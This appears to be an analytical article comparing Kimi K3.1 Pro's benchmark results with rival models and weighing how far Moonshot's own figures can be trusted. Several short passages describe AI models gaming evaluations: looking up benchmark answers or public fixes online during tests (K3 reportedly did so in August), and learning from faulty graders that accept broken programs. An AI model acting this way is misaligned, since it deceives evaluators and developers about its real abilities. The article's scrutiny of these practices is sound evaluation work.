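Kimi K3.1 Pro is 3 points ahead of Sonnet 5.5 on Terminal-Bench but 16.5 points behind it on FrontierCode, most likely because the tests reward different things. On Terminal-Bench, a solution that passes the tests succeeds even if it is clumsy. But a maintainer has to keep working with the code afterwards. According to 杨, Cognition's argument for the first version of FrontierCode was that a decision to merge also depends on whether the change stays within scope, fits the style of the existing code and avoids breaking other features.

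The all-or-nothing blocking checks can turn modest differences in care into a large gap. Suppose two models both write working code in 70% of their attempts, and each change must also pass five other blocking checks. If one model passes each of these 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes all five 59% of the time, and 41% of its attempts survive. At 80% per check, the figures are 33% and 23%. The two models would tie on a test of working code, while one would have nearly twice the other's score on FrontierCode. (The numbers are invented, but the result resembles the gap between Astra and Kimi.)

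Training may push models towards writing code that passes tests. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and a program can easily check whether code passes its tests. It is harder to check automatically whether an experienced developer would want the code. Moonshot has not said how it graded K3.1 Pro's training tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

Contamination is another possibility, because Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, unlike FrontierCode's. The first 74 tasks of the current series came out in July, the same month as K3, and K3.1 Pro followed in October. Moonshot therefore had time to train on them or on tasks modelled on them, as did its competitors. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12.4% on Snorkel AI's list and Sonnet 5.5 scored 64% in Artificial Analysis's run, a rise almost as large as Kimi's (though in a different harness). Sonnet 5.5 also did well on the private FrontierCode tasks,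 so its high Terminal-Bench score can't come from memorizing tasks alone.

The best evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain Kimi's results comes from office work. Kimi scored higher than Opus and Astra on AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks are private, so it doesn't seem to do badly on private tasks in general. Gemini 4 Argon has a similar profile, with the highest score on AutomationBench-AA but only 25.7% on FrontierCode.

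FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects, so the fix may be public even if the test question is secret. A model could look it up during the test. If a scanner flags an attempt for this, the attempt scores zero. The published score does not separate flagged attempts from ordinary failures, so a low score could come from either. AA-Briefcase runs without internet access, so models cannot look up answers online.

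### AutomationBench-AA

Zapier, a company whose software connects business apps, developed AutomationBench to test AI models on routine office work. The 657 private tasks cover finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. Each model works in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and must find the right commands for each app. It gets one attempt per task, with up to 50 turns.

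In an invented example, the task is to update a customer's record, add a line to a spreadsheet and tell the sales team, without emailing the customer. The three actions are objectives, and the ban on emailing is a guardrail. A model that completes two objectives and respects the guardrail scores 67% for the task. If it completes all three but also emails the customer, it scores zero. Programs check the final state of the apps, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

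Gemini 4 Argon leads with 78%. Franzen reports 73% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 70% for Opus 5.5. With 657 tasks, the margin of error for the gap between two models is just under ±5 points if their results are uncorrelated, and about ±3 if the correlation is 0.7. Argon's 5-point lead over Kimi just exceeds the larger margin. Kimi's 4.5-point lead over Astra exceeds only the smaller margin, and its 3-point lead over Opus is about equal to the smaller margin.

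The scores include partial credit, so a model that scores 73% does not necessarily finish 73% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but it completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of the workflows. The lower figure matters more to a company that wants to leave such work unsupervised.

The best models now lose points mainly by breaking guardrails. On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, completes 94% of the objectives but scores only 77.8% once violations count. If the tasks with violations resemble the rest, it breaks a guardrail in about one task in six. Some much older and weaker models, such as Gemma 3 27B, average 0.00 violations, probably because they do too little in the apps to break anything. The test therefore needs to measure both completed objectives and violations.

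### GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase

In the other two office tests, models produce documents that a professional might give a client or manager. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis uses 220 public tasks from a collection by OpenAI. The model receives a request and any reference files, and must produce one or more finished files. It can run code, search the web and look at images. The judge then compares two models' work without knowing which model did which.

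Kimi ranks third with an Elo rating of 1,846, behind Opus 5.5 with 1,866 and Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. These ratings give Opus an expected win rate of 53% against Kimi, and Muse Wonder Full 52%. If Opus and Kimi were compared once on each of the 220 tasks, the win rate would have a margin of error of about ±6.6 percentage points, so a 53% result would be consistent with the two models being equal. The ratings are somewhat more precise than this because they also use comparisons with other models.

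A model's rating can also change when the model itself has not. Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3 at 1,534 when it published K3.1 Pro's results, and its results page later showed 1,543. That 9-point shift is almost half the gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus. The top three models are effectively tied on this test, but K3.1 Pro's 312-point lead over K3 is a clear improvement.

AA-Briefcase uses longer assignments, with 91 private tasks in four business scenarios that each run over several simulated weeks. The model has up to 500 turns per task to find what it needs among thousands of files, including spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts and Slack conversations, and produce deliverables such as a presentation or a memo. Each task starts afresh, and for later weeks every model may receive the same standard versions of earlier work, so that an early mistake does not affect later tasks.

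In AA-Briefcase, judges check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. They also compare pairs of submissions on quality of analysis and on presentation. A statistical model combines these three measures into one rating. The rating therefore depends less on judges' taste than in GDPval-AA, which uses only comparisons.

In July, K3 had already come second to Claude Fable 5 on this test, scoring 1,543 to Fable's 1,574 and meeting 51% of the requirements to Fable's 56%. K3 was more reliable at finding the right content than at making the result look professional. Its analysis rating of 1,754 was slightly above Fable's 1,744, but its presentation rating of 1,471 was well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,660.

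Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase in October with a rating of 1,812. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rating can only be estimated from its index score. K3 is rated 1,496 after Artificial Analysis changed how it fits the ratings. If the roughly 2 index points that K3.1 Pro gained across AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR all came from AA-Briefcase, its rating would be about 1,766, and Sonnet would win 57% of their comparisons. If none of them did, K3.1 Pro would still be near 1,496, and Sonnet would win 86%. The actual rating is probably between these two estimates, so K3.1 Pro could be close to the best model at this kind of work or well behind it.

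The 91 tasks also provide less information than 91 unrelated tasks would, because they come from only four scenarios, and tasks in the same scenario share files and subject matter. A model that suits one of the four imaginary businesses gains on many tasks at once. The ordinary margin of error treats tasks as independent, so it is too narrow for this test.

### The Cyber Index and Agent Arena

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the Cyber Index, up from K3's 41%. Artificial Analysis (2026) built this separate index from three tests of how well models find and fix software vulnerabilities. According to Constantin, Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data.

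Unlike all these tests, Agent Arena uses people's own work instead of fixed tasks. The evaluation company Arena, which runs it, looks for signs of success or failure in real sessions between users and AI agents. The signs are the user confirming that the job is done, praising, complaining or correcting the agent, and shell commands failing. Arena uses them to estimate how much better or worse each model does than the average model, with randomisation to separate the model's effect from other influences.

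Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, based on more than 17,500 sessions. 问舟 (2026) reported the results on 5 November in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Measure (difference from the average model) | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.9% | +5.1% |
| Reliability of shell commands | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| Praise against complaints | +1.3% | +7.7% |
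| Response to corrections | | +6.5% |
| Confirmed success | | +3.9% |

The 12.4-percentage-point improvement in shell commands supports the Terminal-Bench result with data that models could not have memorised. Kimi ranks first among open-weight models on this measure but only fourth on confirmed success, where the user says the task is complete. The two coding tests show a similar pattern, in which Kimi operates a computer very well but its lead shrinks when a person has to accept the result.

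Kimi's 13th place overall on this list is well below its fourth place on the October index. Part of the difference may be that the entry is for Kimi at max effort, while other models could appear at several settings. Users also bring their own work, much of which is probably easier than a Terminal-Bench task, so an advantage on very hard problems counts for less. User reactions are a rough measure too, because people may praise a pleasant answer that is wrong or leave without commenting on a good one.

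## Independent tests of science, knowledge and document reading

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much weaker at science than at coding and office work. It trails Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by 16 to 31 points on the newest science tests, but scores about as well as they do on long documents. Artificial Analysis ran all the tests in this table.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
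|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% | 61% | | |
| HLE-Diamond | 27% | 37% | 68% | 64% | at most 60% |
| CritPt | 23% | 25% | 32% | | |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40.5% | 45% | 61% | 72% (high effort) | at most 69% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 8% | 34% | 59% | 63% | at most 58% |
| GDP.pdf | 22% | 31% | 26% | 33.2% (September) | at most 33% |

For the newer tests, Artificial Analysis names the leading models, and Gemini 4 Argon is not among them, so its entries show the highest score it could have had. Argon probably still beat Kimi on several of these tests, because it finished 4 points ahead on the revised index and the coding and automation tests together explain none of that lead. Argon's better result on AutomationBench-AA adds a quarter of a point, the two models tie on FrontierCode, and Kimi did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

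### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. According to Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and 14% require the model to understand a picture or diagram.

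Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images. Each model answers every question once, and another language model checks the answer against the reference, allowing small differences in numbers. Kimi scores 52%, 9 points below Opus 5.5. The margin of error for that gap is about ±3 points even if the two models' results are unrelated, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

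HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the models no tools, so they can't search for answers. Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, and Kimi scores 37%.

The knowledge half is harder for the best models. Opus and Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but Opus scores 58% on knowledge and Astra 50%. Astra therefore trails Opus by 4 points overall entirely because of questions that require obscure knowledge.

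### Why the gap grew from 9 to 31 points

Between the two versions of the test, Kimi's score fell by 15 points and Opus's rose by 7. If the test had only become harder or easier, both scores would have moved in the same direction. Chance is also very unlikely to explain the change, because the margin of error for the new gap is about ±4 points. The older Kimi K3's score fell even further, from 46.9% to 26.9%, so the training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro can't be the only cause.

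Removing faulty questions could explain Opus's rise, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong. If one question in ten had a wrong reference answer, a model that correctly answered 68% of the sound questions would score 61% on the old exam and 68% on the cleaned one, as Opus did. But the same correction would raise Kimi's score from 52% to 58%, so the drop left to explain would be 21 points instead of 15.

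The mix of questions also changed, most visibly in the share with images, which is 272 of 1,000 in HLE-Diamond and zero in Artificial Analysis's run of the old exam. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 52% on the text questions and failed every image question, its total would have been 38%, almost its actual score. It is unlikely to have failed them all, though, because Kimi accepts images and Artificial Analysis lists K3 at 81% on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual reasoning. Image questions also can't fully explain K3's fall. Even if K3 got all of them wrong, its total would imply 37% on the text questions, 10 points less than on the old exam.

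If Kimi is weak on obscure facts, a larger share of knowledge questions would lower its score too. For example, a score of 52% on the reasoning half would mean it scored 22% on the knowledge half. Kimi's scores on the two halves would show whether this happened.

The remaining possible explanation is contamination. The old exam's questions had been public for more than a year when K3 came out. A model that had memorised the answers would lose its advantage wherever the new version changed them, and would get those questions wrong if it repeated the old answers. But HLE-Diamond consists of refined questions from the same exam, so memorised answers should still help with every question that kept its meaning. If the two versions were otherwise equally hard for K3.1 Pro, contamination would explain the difference in scores only if the model had memorised about a quarter of the answers it didn't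 know and then got no benefit from them on the new version.

The gains from K3 to K3.1 Pro are also evidence against new memorisation. The score rose by 5 points on the old exam and by 10 on HLE-Diamond. If Moonshot's later training had included the old questions, the larger gain should have been on the old exam. This comparison can't show whether K3's original training data, which K3.1 Pro inherited, included those questions.

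The exam's makers kept a private set of questions to detect overfitting, but Kimi has no published score on it. The evidence therefore fits a mixture of cleaning that helped Opus, harder material for Kimi, and perhaps some memorised answers. Comparing scores on only the text questions that are identical in both versions would separate the effect of the new mix of questions from the other causes. HLE-Diamond is the better guide for choosing a model because its questions have been checked more.

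### CritPt

CritPt consists of 70 research-level physics problems written by researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. Answers can be numbers, formulas or Python functions, and the researchers' server grades them. On the first version of CritPt, Franzen reports 25% for Kimi and 32% for Opus. That 7-point gap is within the margin of error, which is about ±8 points even if the two models' results on the same problems have a correlation of 0.7.

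For version 2, the authors revised the problems, and Artificial Analysis gave the models an offline sandbox for running Python. The score counts only a hard subset of 40 problems, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Kimi scores 45% on this subset, Opus 61% and Astra 72%. Kimi and Opus ran at maximum effort, while Astra ran at high effort, which is below its top setting.

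Surprisingly, every score is higher on the hard subset than on the original test, so the revision and the sandbox must have made a large difference. If Opus and Kimi also solve the 30 omitted problems, they would score 78% and 69% on all 70, compared with 32% and 25% on the first version. The published results don't separate the effect of better-worded problems from that of being able to run computations.

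The same calculation shows that Kimi hardly lost ground to Opus between the versions. On all 70 problems, the gap would be 9 points, close to the original 7. It is 16 on the hard subset mainly because the subset omits problems that both models would solve. (If Kimi fails some of the 30, the gap on the full set is wider.)

With only 40 problems, the margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is ±21 points if their results are unrelated and ±12 if the correlation between them is 0.7. Kimi's 27-point deficit to Astra exceeds both margins, but its 16-point deficit to Opus exceeds only the smaller one. Its 4.5-point gain over K3 is within both, so it could be chance.

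### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science allows the most direct comparison with Kimi's coding results. Its 70 tasks come from real research: 19 from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the earth sciences. The tasks are public, and experts review each one. The model works at a command line and passes a task only if its result meets every test.

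Kimi succeeded in 34% of its attempts, Opus in 59% and Astra in 63%. Kimi's deficits of 25 and 29 points exceed the margin of error, which is about ±16 points if the results are statistically independent.

Kimi scores 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, but 34% on the science test. Both tests use the same harness, kind of grading and limit of 30 seconds per shell command, and the science test allows twice as many steps. Astra scores about the same on both. Kimi's lower score on the science test is therefore unlikely to come from difficulty operating the computer.

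Scientific judgement is a more likely weakness. For example, a model might have to estimate a growth rate from noisy measurements. It could read the files, then write and run a program without error, but still get the wrong answer because its method treats repeated measurements of one sample as independent. Low scores on HLE-Diamond and CritPt fit this explanation, since neither test involves a command line.

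Moonshot's priorities may have contributed to the deficit. Its one-sentence description of the model lists coding, 3D modelling and financial research as the major advances and does not mention science. Moonshot's own figures for Terminal-Bench-Science show a similar deficit. Contamination may also have raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the public tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Kimi improved at science, however. K3 succeeded in about 17 of 210 attempts (8%), and K3.1 Pro in about 71 (34%). K3.1 Pro scored far above the next open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (13%), and also beat Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 (20%). Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored below 10%.

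### GDP.pdf

Kimi does better when it is given the facts it needs. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 100 questions about professional documents that total 4,592 pages. The evidence may be spread across tables, charts, footnotes and exclusion clauses. The model must answer in one turn without tools, and an attempt earns credit only if it meets every criterion.

Every model receives the extracted text of all pages, and models that accept images also receive page images where size limits allow. Artificial Analysis avoids the developers' own PDF features because they could affect the result independently of the model, so the scores may not match what a person gets by uploading a file to a chatbot. A language model then grades the answer on each criterion separately, without access to the document or the name of the model that wrote the answer.

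Kimi scores 31%, 9 points more than K3 and 5 more than Opus. Muse Wonder Full had the highest score in late October, with 33%. Astra scored 33.2% with the September setup, which was slightly different.

Each question has about 13 criteria. If a model meets each one independently, Kimi's score of 31% corresponds to meeting 91% of the criteria, and Opus's 26% to meeting 90%. Failures probably cluster in difficult documents, which would make the true shares of criteria met somewhat lower. The best models still get something wrong in about two out of three attempts, so a person has to check the answers.

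The test has 100 documents, so the 5-point gap between Kimi and Opus is within the margin of error, even if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.7. On quality alone, the test gives no good reason to prefer either model for reading documents.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge across 42 topics, including law, health, business and software, and models can answer "I don't know". The October index used a version with 6,000 questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000, after Artificial Analysis removed easy and public questions, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones.

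The test produces two scores because a model can know a lot and still guess recklessly. If C is the number of correct answers, I the number of incorrect ones and N the number of questions, then

accuracy = C / N

hallucination rate = I / (N − C)

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are false answers rather than partial answers or abstentions. The non-hallucination score is 1 minus this rate. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines the other 30 has an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 40% (20 of 50) and a non-hallucination score of 60%.

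The hallucination rate measures false answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can rise sharply even when the number of false answers barely changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 33% for Kimi K2.6 to 46% for K3, while the hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. K2.6 gave false answers to about 26 of every 100 questions and K3 to about 28. The rate rose mainly because K3 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer questions in the group used to calculate it.

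Anthropic's models have shown a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, answered more often when it was unsure than Opus 4.8 did. Its accuracy rose by 7 points, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Opus 5.5 leads version 1.1 with a net score of 48 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones). Its accuracy is therefore between 48%, if it never answered incorrectly, and 74%, if it never declined to answer. K3's results on the older version give a net score of about 18. The versions are not strictly comparable, but models scored only 2 points lower on average on the new one, so Opus's lead over K3 is large.

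Kimi K3.1 Pro's AA-Omniscience score has to be estimated from its total on the revised index. Subtracting its results on the other tests leaves about 17 points for AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase together. Its AA-Briefcase rating is below Sonnet 5.5's and probably no lower than K3's, which leaves roughly 7 to 9.5 points for AA-Omniscience, out of a possible 15. K3 earned about 7 on the older version. Opus's net score is worth between 9 and 10 points for any accuracy up to 65%, so K3.1 Pro is probably behind Opus, though it could be close.

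Moonshot reports a much larger improvement on a test of its own. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that the company asked questions designed to provoke mistakes, divided the answers into separate claims and counted the false ones. The share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. This rate covers all claims, including those in otherwise correct answers, so it can't be compared with the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. A model could also lower it by adding more true claims to each answer.

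### SciCode and AA-LCR

On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61%, only 2 points above K3. This is another sign that its progress in general coding did not fully carry over to science. In September, Artificial Analysis changed the grading software so that slow but correct programs no longer count as failures.

AA-LCR tests reasoning across several long documents. Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the test's reference answers in September, and K3 was already close to the maximum score. The revised index includes neither test.

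## Moonshot's own comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic models

Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes a chart of 14 evaluations in coding, science and knowledge work. As in the independent tests, the model did well on long coding jobs and financial documents and poorly on science. This table gives eight of the company's results, including six for which Franzen quotes scores for all three models.

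| Test | Task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | Software projects lasting hours | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at a command line | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex tasks for agents | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| BenchCAD with tools | Rebuilding 3D objects in code | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
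| BenchCAD without tools | Rebuilding 3D objects in code | 72.8 | 73.0 | |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Analysis of financial documents | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Frontier Finance | Investment research | 58.6 | | |

Kimi leads on three of the six tests with complete results, comes second on one and last on two. Willison read Moonshot's figures as placing Kimi about level with Opus and Astra. In a simple average of the six tests, Kimi comes last with 59.3, behind Opus with 62.8 and Astra with 60.2. Without Terminal-Bench-Science, it comes first with 63.5, ahead of Opus with 62.7 and Astra with 58.6.

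### What the tests ask of a model

SWE-Marathon gives a model a whole engineering project that takes several hours. A Tabbit guide to the older Kimi K3's benchmarks warns that the test has few tasks and that Moonshot ran K3's trials itself. The scores are consistent with 20 tasks. All six models on K3's Hugging Face model card have whole-number scores, from 13.0 to K3's 42.0, as they would if each model made five attempts at each task, or 100 in total. K3.1 Pro's 51.7% would then be 31 successes in 60 attempts, or three per task.

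If there are 20 tasks and each model attempts each task once, the margin of error for the gap between two models is about ±31 points when their results are uncorrelated and ±17 points when the correlation is 0.7. Kimi's leads of 5 points over Opus and 9 over Astra are well within both margins.

On Agents' Last Exam, the three models are within 1.4 points of each other. Even if their results on the same tasks had a correlation of 0.7, the test would need about 2,900 tasks for a 1.4-point lead to exceed the margin of error, so the result is best read as a tie. K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 is much larger. K3 scored 28.3 in July, second among six models whose scores ranged from 20.4 to 29.6.

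OfficeQA Pro v2 uses real financial documents. According to 字母榜, the model has to find the relevant ones, check whether their figures contradict each other, and calculate the answer in several steps. Maier (2026) adds in the newsletter post *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the documents are scans, so a misread digit can make the answer wrong even when the calculation is correct. K3.1 Pro scored 64.4 on this version. K3 scored 63.3 on an earlier version of the test, so the two scores can't be compared.

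新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！* describes Frontier Finance as covering a wider range of investment work, from choosing companies to analysing their profits. Radar Digital's *Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with advances in AI and 3D* (2026) lists Kimi first on OfficeQA Pro v2 and second on Frontier Finance.

BenchCAD tests whether a model can write code that recreates an object in three dimensions from pictures of it at several angles. Computer-aided design (CAD) programs describe a shape as a series of operations, such as drawing a circle, extending it into a cylinder and cutting a hole through it. The model must therefore work out the object's dimensions as well as its appearance.

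On BenchCAD, tools add 20 points to Kimi's score and 23 to Opus's. The two are almost equal without tools, so Opus's 3.5-point lead with tools comes from making better use of them. Tools probably help because a model that can run its own code can inspect the result and correct it. 新智元 watched Kimi do this in a trial outside the benchmark. Kimi wrote a 608-line script for the 3D program Blender from a hand-drawn sketch of an aircraft, compared the rendered result with the sketch and made corrections. The finished 3D model was 6.199 metres long, against 6.2 in the sketch.

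### How Moonshot produced the figures

According to Maier's summary of the footnotes, Moonshot ran Kimi at maximum reasoning effort, mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The rivals' scores come from public leaderboards, other companies' posts and system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models), and Moonshot's own runs. Scores in the same row may therefore come from different harnesses, effort settings and numbers of attempts.

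Moonshot probably ran Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and copied Opus's and Astra's scores from someone who had run them five times. Kimi's 65.7% equals 130 successes in 198 attempts, which is three attempts at each of the 66 tasks. No whole number of successes out of 198 gives Opus's 66.4% or Astra's 58.2%, but with five attempts per task, 219 and 192 successes out of 330 do. Unusual handling of failed runs could also explain the mismatch.

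Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and all three scores are consistent with three attempts per task, with 80 successes out of 210 for Kimi, 133 for Opus and 143 for Astra. No other number of attempts up to five fits any of the scores, so in this row at least, the models had the same number of attempts.

Moonshot ran Kimi in Claude Code, which is surprising because Moonshot has its own harness, Kimi Code. This may have put Kimi at a slight disadvantage, because Anthropic has had more opportunity to adapt Claude Code to its own models.

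Changing the harness barely affected K3's DeepSWE score, which SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型* lists as 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-swe-agent. K3's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 varied more, from 88.3% in Kimi Code to 85.0% in Artificial Analysis's run, although the runs may have differed in other ways too. If Kimi and Opus were 3 points apart in the same harness, a change that large in one model's score could erase or double the gap.

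On OfficeQA, Moonshot gave zero to rivals' attempts that looked up the reference answers online. Some such rule is necessary because a model that finds the answers hasn't shown it can do the analysis, but a zero assumes it would have failed without looking. Excluding those attempts instead would raise Opus's score from 62.2 to above Kimi's 64.4 if they made up more than 3.4% of Opus's total (62.2 / 0.966 = 64.4). For Astra to catch up, the share would have to be over 15%. The rule could therefore account for Kimi's lead over Opus, but probably not its lead over Astra.

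Maier describes the rule only for competitors' attempts. It should also apply to Kimi's, especially since K3 searched for a benchmark's answers in August.

Moonshot also changed how it reported ProgramBench, a test of recreating software, by giving the share of attempts above a threshold it chose instead of the raw score. A threshold can reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model passes 94% of the checks on each of three programs, and another passes 100%, 100% and 50%. The first has the higher average, 94% to 83%, but with a threshold of 95% it scores zero and the second scores 67%. A threshold can be the better measure if nearly working software is useless, but a company that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick one that favors its own model.

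### Do the company's figures look inflated?

Moonshot and Artificial Analysis both report results on the two Terminal-Bench tests, which allows a direct check.

| Test | Model | Moonshot's figure | Artificial Analysis's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7% | 67% | −1 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% | below 67% | |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 59.1% | −1 |
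| Terminal-Bench-Science | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 34% | +4 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 59% | +4 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 63% | +5 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reports a lower score for Kimi than Artificial Analysis does. Moonshot's results put Kimi just behind Opus, while Artificial Analysis puts it first. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If a model solves a third of the tasks half the time and gets the same result every time on the rest, chance in individual attempts can put the scores from two runs on the same tasks up to about 6 points apart.

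On Terminal-Bench-Science, Moonshot's score for Kimi is 4 points higher than Artificial Analysis's, and its scores for Opus and Astra are higher by about the same amount. Luck could explain one of these differences but would rarely raise all three scores together, so a difference in setup is more likely, such as a harness that gives every model better tools. This didn't help Kimi relative to its rivals. Kimi trails Opus by 25 points in both sets of results, and Astra by 30 in Moonshot's and 29 in Artificial Analysis's.

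These two tests therefore give no sign that Moonshot inflated Kimi's scores. Moonshot also published a result it could have left out, in which Kimi does far worse than both rivals.

The evidence is weaker for the tests on which Kimi leads, because they have no independent results. SWE-Marathon deserves the most caution. Moonshot's July score of 42.0 for K3 is almost the same as Astra's 42.5 in October, yet Artificial Analysis put Astra 9 points above K3 on the October index and measured 59% for Astra and 13% for K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi models may be better at long projects than at short command-line tasks. The small number of tasks or differences between Moonshot's runs and those of other companies could also explain the result.

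OfficeQA is roughly comparable to GDP.pdf, the independent test of long professional documents. On GDP.pdf, Kimi scored 5 points above Opus and about 2 below Astra, with both differences within the margin of error. This supports Moonshot's finding that Kimi is competitive with Opus on documents, but it doesn't support a 10-point lead over Astra. However, GDP.pdf gives the model the right document and no tools, while OfficeQA also requires it to search.

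Some press coverage mixes Moonshot's figures with independent ones, which makes Moonshot's harder to judge. 新智元 describes a rise on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 13% to 65.7%, but the first figure is Artificial Analysis's score for K3 and the second is Moonshot's score for K3.1 Pro. The error is harmless here because Artificial Analysis and Moonshot report nearly the same score for K3.1 Pro.

Franzen also reports an allegation on the social network X that influencers were paid to promote the model. Praise from users there is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

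### Moonshot's internal tests

Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon is Moonshot's own test of coding agents on engineering tasks with many steps. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%. Outsiders can't check these figures. According to Tabbit, neither the tasks nor the grading program was public for the previous version. Moonshot also chooses both the training tasks and the test tasks, so the test tasks may resemble the training tasks even if none are identical.

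Although the test is internal, there is some evidence that it is fair. In July, Moonshot published version 2.0 scores of 72.9 for K3 and 76.9 for a competing model. A company that had designed the test to make its own model win would be unlikely to have published those scores.

The gain of about 5 points is also far smaller than the 54-point gain Artificial Analysis measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If both results are right, K3 was already fairly good at the kind of coding Moonshot tests internally, and the later training mainly fixed problems that showed up on the new Terminal-Bench. K3's high scores on older coding tests fit this explanation.

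Moonshot used another internal test, xdev-bench-hard, to measure how well its models exploit known software vulnerabilities. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with cyberattack material left in solved 90.5%. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, which gives higher figures than allowing only one (pass@1). If all the tasks were equally hard, 81.0% within three attempts would correspond to about 43% in one, because 1 − (1 − 0.43)³ is about 0.81.

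Independent results support the claim of a large rise. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, a security test by Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from K3's 58%. But only Moonshot has the version trained on the full data, so nobody else can measure how much removing some of the data reduced the model's abilities.

### Moonshot's explanation of the improvement

Moonshot attributes the gains to much more reinforcement learning, on hundreds of kinds of task at once. This takes more than extra computing power, because the model has to make huge numbers of attempts, each in its own isolated computer. Many attempts are long, and slow ones can hold up the rest. Moonshot rebuilt the software that schedules the attempts, runs the isolated computers and handles long contexts. It also added a shared system for checking the quality of the training environments (the tasks, their simulated surroundings and their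 graders).

A faulty environment can make training harmful or wasteful. If a grader accepts a broken program, the model learns to write broken programs, and more training strengthens the habit. If a fault in a simulated app makes a task impossible, the attempts use up computing power and teach the model nothing. Moonshot said it aimed for each additional unit of computing power to bring a stable and predictable improvement.

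Moonshot illustrates the problem with a project that K3.1 Pro did itself. The model built a simulator of human walking from an open-source anatomical model with 402 muscle components, and trained a controller to move the body. The simulated person collapsed within seconds at first, but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward failed to improve the arm movements, K3.1 Pro tested the simulator and found 36 errors in how it calculated the leverage of the shoulder muscles. Continuing to adjust the reward would have trained the controller on faulty physics. Moonshot chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often the model notices such errors.

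The general explanation is plausible. K3.1 Pro started from K3 and has the same number of parameters, so a larger network can't account for the improvement. The largest gains also came in agentic tests, whose results a program can often check. Moonshot reports consistent gains in every domain, but in independent tests K3.1 Pro gained 54 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and only 2 each on SciCode and the first version of CritPt.

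The explanation can't be made much more precise because, as Maier points out, Moonshot has not published the training data or the amount of computing power it used. Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from mid-training, a stage between basic text prediction and reinforcement learning, which suggests that K3.1 Pro differs from K3 in more than its reinforcement learning. To separate the causes, Moonshot would have to train one version of K3 with only the extra computing power and another with only the new environments.

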